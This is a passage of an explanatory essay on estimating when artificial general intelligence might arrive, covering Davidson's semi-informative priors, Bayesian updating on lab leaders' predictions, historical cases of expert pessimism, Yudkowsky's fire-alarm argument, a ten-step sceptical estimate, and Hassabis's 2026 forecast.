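In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used the same rule to calculate a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, then explained why he didn't trust it. In 1956 the rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. A person who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure. Using monthly instead of yearly trials also raises the ten-year figure from 91% to 99%. The length of a trial hardly matters now, because with monthly trials the chance for the next five years is 60/901, or 6.7%.

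### A less hopeful starting point

Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability". If that probability is 1/N and the rest of Laplace's method stays the same, the chance of success within m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2.

To choose a value, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects had taken. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. He settled on 1/300, with 1/1,000 to 1/100 as a reasonable range. From 2026, 1/300 gives a 1.3% chance of AGI within five years, and the range gives 0.5% to 2.9%.

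He then questioned whether to count years at all. If AGI depends on how much research people do, or on how much computation they use, a trial could be a 1% increase in either total. A doubling contains about 70 such increases, so a few years of rapid growth can include more trials than several slow decades. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, with trials counted from 1956.

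| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Combining the three methods, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices that he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

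Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report of that name, notes that the results depend very heavily on the first-trial probability, a subjective choice. When the guide appeared on LessWrong, one reader called the method useless because AGI research had no clear-cut first trial. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to even odds of success within 299 years. A person who rejects the idea of a first trial can still ask whether those odds are sensible for a project of this kind.

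A more serious problem is that the method ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI. Davidson acknowledged this, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term estimates too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, AI systems can write working software and solve research-level mathematics, so this omission may now make the estimates too low. The method provides a starting estimate to adjust using other evidence.

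### What the claim adds

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance of AGI within five years. She thinks laboratory leaders would be 95% likely to say "within five years" if it were true, and 80% likely if it were false, because they also have investors and governments to persuade.

If a reader starts out thinking AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, it arrives in time in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. Leaders in the field predict it in 95 of those 100, but they also predict it in 720 of the 900 futures in which it doesn't arrive in time. The prediction is therefore correct in 95 of the 815 futures in which they make it, or about 12%. Hearing it should raise the reader's estimate by less than two percentage points.

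The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.19. To update her estimate, the reader converts her probability into odds and multiplies them by this ratio. For example, a 10% chance that AGI is near is odds of 1 to 9. A test result ten times more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't would raise those odds to 10 to 9, or about 53%. Such a result might be independent testers watching one system learn several unfamiliar professions and then practise them reliably for months.

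In this example, the absence of the claim would be more informative than the claim itself. If the leaders stopped predicting AGI within five years, the likelihood ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25, and her estimate would fall from 10% to 2.7%.

Ten independent claims, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise a 10% estimate to 38%, but claims from leaders who influence one another add much less. A leader repeating the same claim is no reason to raise the estimate again.

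### "They have always been wrong"

People often respond to a new claim by saying that predictions of AGI have always been wrong, for decades. In the example, those failures are a good reason to set the second probability as high as 0.8, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1, where the claim has no effect. But they can't show that a claim makes AGI less likely. That would be true only if leaders predicted AGI more often when it is far away than when it is near, and a record of only failures includes no cases in which it was near.

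The failed predictions are also evidence that AGI is hard to build, but the base rate already includes that evidence. Twenty wrong predictions of AGI by 1990 add only one fact about AGI, that nobody had built it by then. With Davidson's central value, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. He concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that an estimate below about 5% has to come mostly from a prior belief that such a project would take centuries.

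A speaker's bad record is little evidence against a measurement that someone else made. If outside testers find that a system can do a month of unfamiliar work, Herbert Simon's mistaken predictions in 1960 are no reason to doubt their finding.

Measurements can also raise false alarms. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, points out that the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, such as beating a chess champion, which Deep Blue did. A surprising result may therefore deserve a smaller likelihood ratio than it first seems to, and asking who chose the tasks and how much help the system had is a way to estimate how much smaller.

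### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

Experts have also been too pessimistic. Yudkowsky gives two examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he directed the first one in 1942. Both stories are broadly true, but some details are doubtful.

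The fifty-year figure comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes reproduces. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which he recalled predicting that flight "would not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered his brother saying a thousand years. All three recollections date from after the brothers had succeeded, so the number is unreliable, but Wilbur was pessimistic in each of them.

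Wilbur Wright made his forecast in the summer of 1901 because the brothers' glider had produced much less lift than their calculations predicted. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, they built a wind tunnel that autumn and tested 38 model wings, each at 45 angles. By mid-December they had traced the main error to Smeaton's coefficient, a number that engineers had accepted for almost 150 years. This better measurement made Wilbur's forecast out of date within months.

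In the Paris speech, Wilbur Wright said the experience had cured him of making predictions, but in January of the same year he had stood by one. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to the engineer who advised the brothers, he maintained that rivals would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Aviation had overconfident optimists too. Wright noted in the letter that three rivals had promised two years earlier to surpass the brothers within three months.

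*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes the exchange behind Fermi's 90%. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had thought of the chain reaction, took the idea to Isidor Rabi, who asked Fermi about it. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that he meant a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

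A 10% chance is not a confident denial. Yudkowsky believes Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits he has no citation, so that claim is best left out. Like Wright, Fermi made measurements, and by 1940 his team had confirmed that a splitting uranium nucleus released several neutrons. Argonne National Laboratory's *The "Last Universal Scientist" Takes Charge* says this made a chain reaction a strong possibility.

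The two cases show that experts can be too pessimistic even about something they are about to achieve themselves. We can't use them to estimate how often expert pessimism is wrong. People tell these stories because success followed so quickly, and they rarely tell the ones in which an expert said "fifty years" and was right.

### Why there may be no alarm

Yudkowsky uses the two cases to argue that people shouldn't wait for a clear signal before they prepare for AGI. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He thinks they were afraid of looking foolish, and that the main purpose of a fire alarm is to make it socially acceptable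 to leave.

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that nothing short of AGI itself could serve as a clear public signal that AGI is near, because critics can always say after a success that the task was easier than it looked. Most experts also know less than the people on the leading project, so the goal may look distant to them until someone reaches it. One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, since even just before the successful roll, the expected wait is still 20 rolls.

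At one conference, a panel mostly agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best systems then scored between 50% and 60%. A few months later there was a breakthrough on those puzzles, though it fell short of 80%.

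Another reader, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, replied that his argument was not probabilistic enough, because even a lack of evidence should affect one's estimate. Ambiguous evidence should too. Three independent signs, each twice as likely to appear if AGI is near than if it isn't, would raise an estimate from 10% to 47%, although a critic could explain away any one of them. So one careful person doesn't need an alarm, but a government or a profession might, because its members have to act together.

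People can also agree on an alarm in advance. A third reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing a somewhat arbitrary milestone and training people to respond to it. Sarma and colleagues propose such milestones for governments, whose planners would reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks unaided, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

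Yudkowsky's essay also predicted, loosely, that it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten years away only when the signs were blatant, very soon before the end. Company leaders and many researchers now say so openly, so either AGI is very close or he misjudged how long people would hold back. He was right that people would go on disagreeing, as they did about Astra.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Some sceptics calculate a probability instead of extrapolating from past failures. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that must happen and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, so he had no obvious commercial reason to be pessimistic.

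| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
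| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The method is valid if the list of steps is right and each probability assumes success at all the earlier steps. But with ten steps, small changes to each probability greatly change the product. The typical probability here is about 58%. If it were 79%, the product would be 10%, and at 93% it would be about 50%.

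The usual objection is that estimates like these understate how much the steps depend on one another. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Someone who considers each step separately will give it a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten such figures gives 0.4%. But the chance that all ten steps succeed is 60% if progress is easy and almost zero if it is hard, so the true chance is about 30%. Success at the first step is evidence that progress is easy, so it should raise the estimate for the second from 57.5% to 82%.

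Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low answer, but say they accounted for the success of earlier steps when estimating later ones. For instance, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also thought such a world would face a higher risk of war and heavy regulation, so dependence between steps can lower the total as well as raise it.

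That is fair in principle, but the result depends heavily on a few guesses. The 16% for running costs is based on a comparison with the human brain's computing power. The paper's range for what an AGI might need runs from 10,000 times less than the brain to 10,000 times more. Raising the 16% to 80% would raise the final estimate to 2%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates a 0.4% chance of something much harder to reach than AGI in the usual sense. It requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost and on a large scale. The paper gives a 60% chance that researchers will have the necessary algorithms by 2043. Anyone who cites the 0.4% against a claim about what a laboratory will build is comparing two different events.

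### Reading Hassabis's estimate

A reader can deal with most claims in five steps:

1. Restate the claim as an event, a date and a probability.
2. Find a base rate for that event over the same period.
3. Ask how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were false.
4. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker, without counting anything twice.
5. Write down what should happen by a certain date if the claim is true.

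In October 2026 Demis Hassabis predicted AGI within two to three years, or by October 2029 at the latest. He means a system with the full range of the human brain's abilities, including athletic skill and the ability to come up with new physics. Tom's Guide quotes him as saying "It's soon" but gives no probability.

Laplace's rule gives a 3/74 chance, or about 4%, of AGI within three years, and Davidson's central value gives 0.8%. Both figures are for AGI that does cognitive work, so the base rate for Hassabis's target should be lower.

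Hassabis has commercial and political reasons to say that AGI is near, so his prediction alone is weak evidence. The change in his estimate is more informative. According to Tom's Guide, he was still saying five to ten years in December 2025, and he would have been less likely to shorten that estimate if his laboratory's progress had been disappointing. A reader who thinks the change is one and a half times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not would raise a 4% probability that AGI is near to about 6%.

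Independent test results could change the estimate much more. If the past year's public results are five times as likely if cognitive AGI is at most three years away as if it is further off, the estimate rises from 6% to 24%. A ratio of two would give 11%, and a ratio of ten would give 39%. These ratios are illustrative, but they show that readers who disagree about the date should argue about the tests rather than about Hassabis. Even if a ratio of five is right, 24% is somewhat too high, because he based his estimate partly on the progress of agents, which the tests also measure. The increase should be much smaller for his own target, because hardly any of the tests involve athletic skill or new theories of physics.

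Readers can use his list of missing abilities to check the claim before 2029. Suppose a reader thinks that AI systems have an 80% chance of learning continually from experience by the end of 2027 if AGI is on schedule, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Her 24% estimate should rise to 39% if they do and fall to about 10% if they don't. Writing these estimates down now will make it harder to explain away the result later.

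### Preparing without picking a date

Two readers who end up at probabilities of 11% and 39% may still agree about what to do. For example, a precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm is worth buying at any probability above 5%. Rabi used the same reasoning in his reply to Fermi.

Acting as if one date were certain is risky, because some choices turn out well only if that date is right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention people who expect AGI so soon that they neglect saving money or having children. Those people will be much worse off if it takes 30 years. A government that never learns to test dangerous systems because it assumes AGI is 30 years away will be badly unprepared if it arrives in three.

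Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible conflict over Taiwan. The planners prepare for it because it is plausible and would have serious consequences, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Preparing can also mean starting long before an event is expected. Yudkowsky cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

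Probabilities still matter because nobody can prepare fully for every scenario. A government might reasonably fund model testing and emergency plans if it thought there was a 5% chance of AGI within three years, but wait for much stronger evidence before redesigning its pension system or telling students not to train as doctors.
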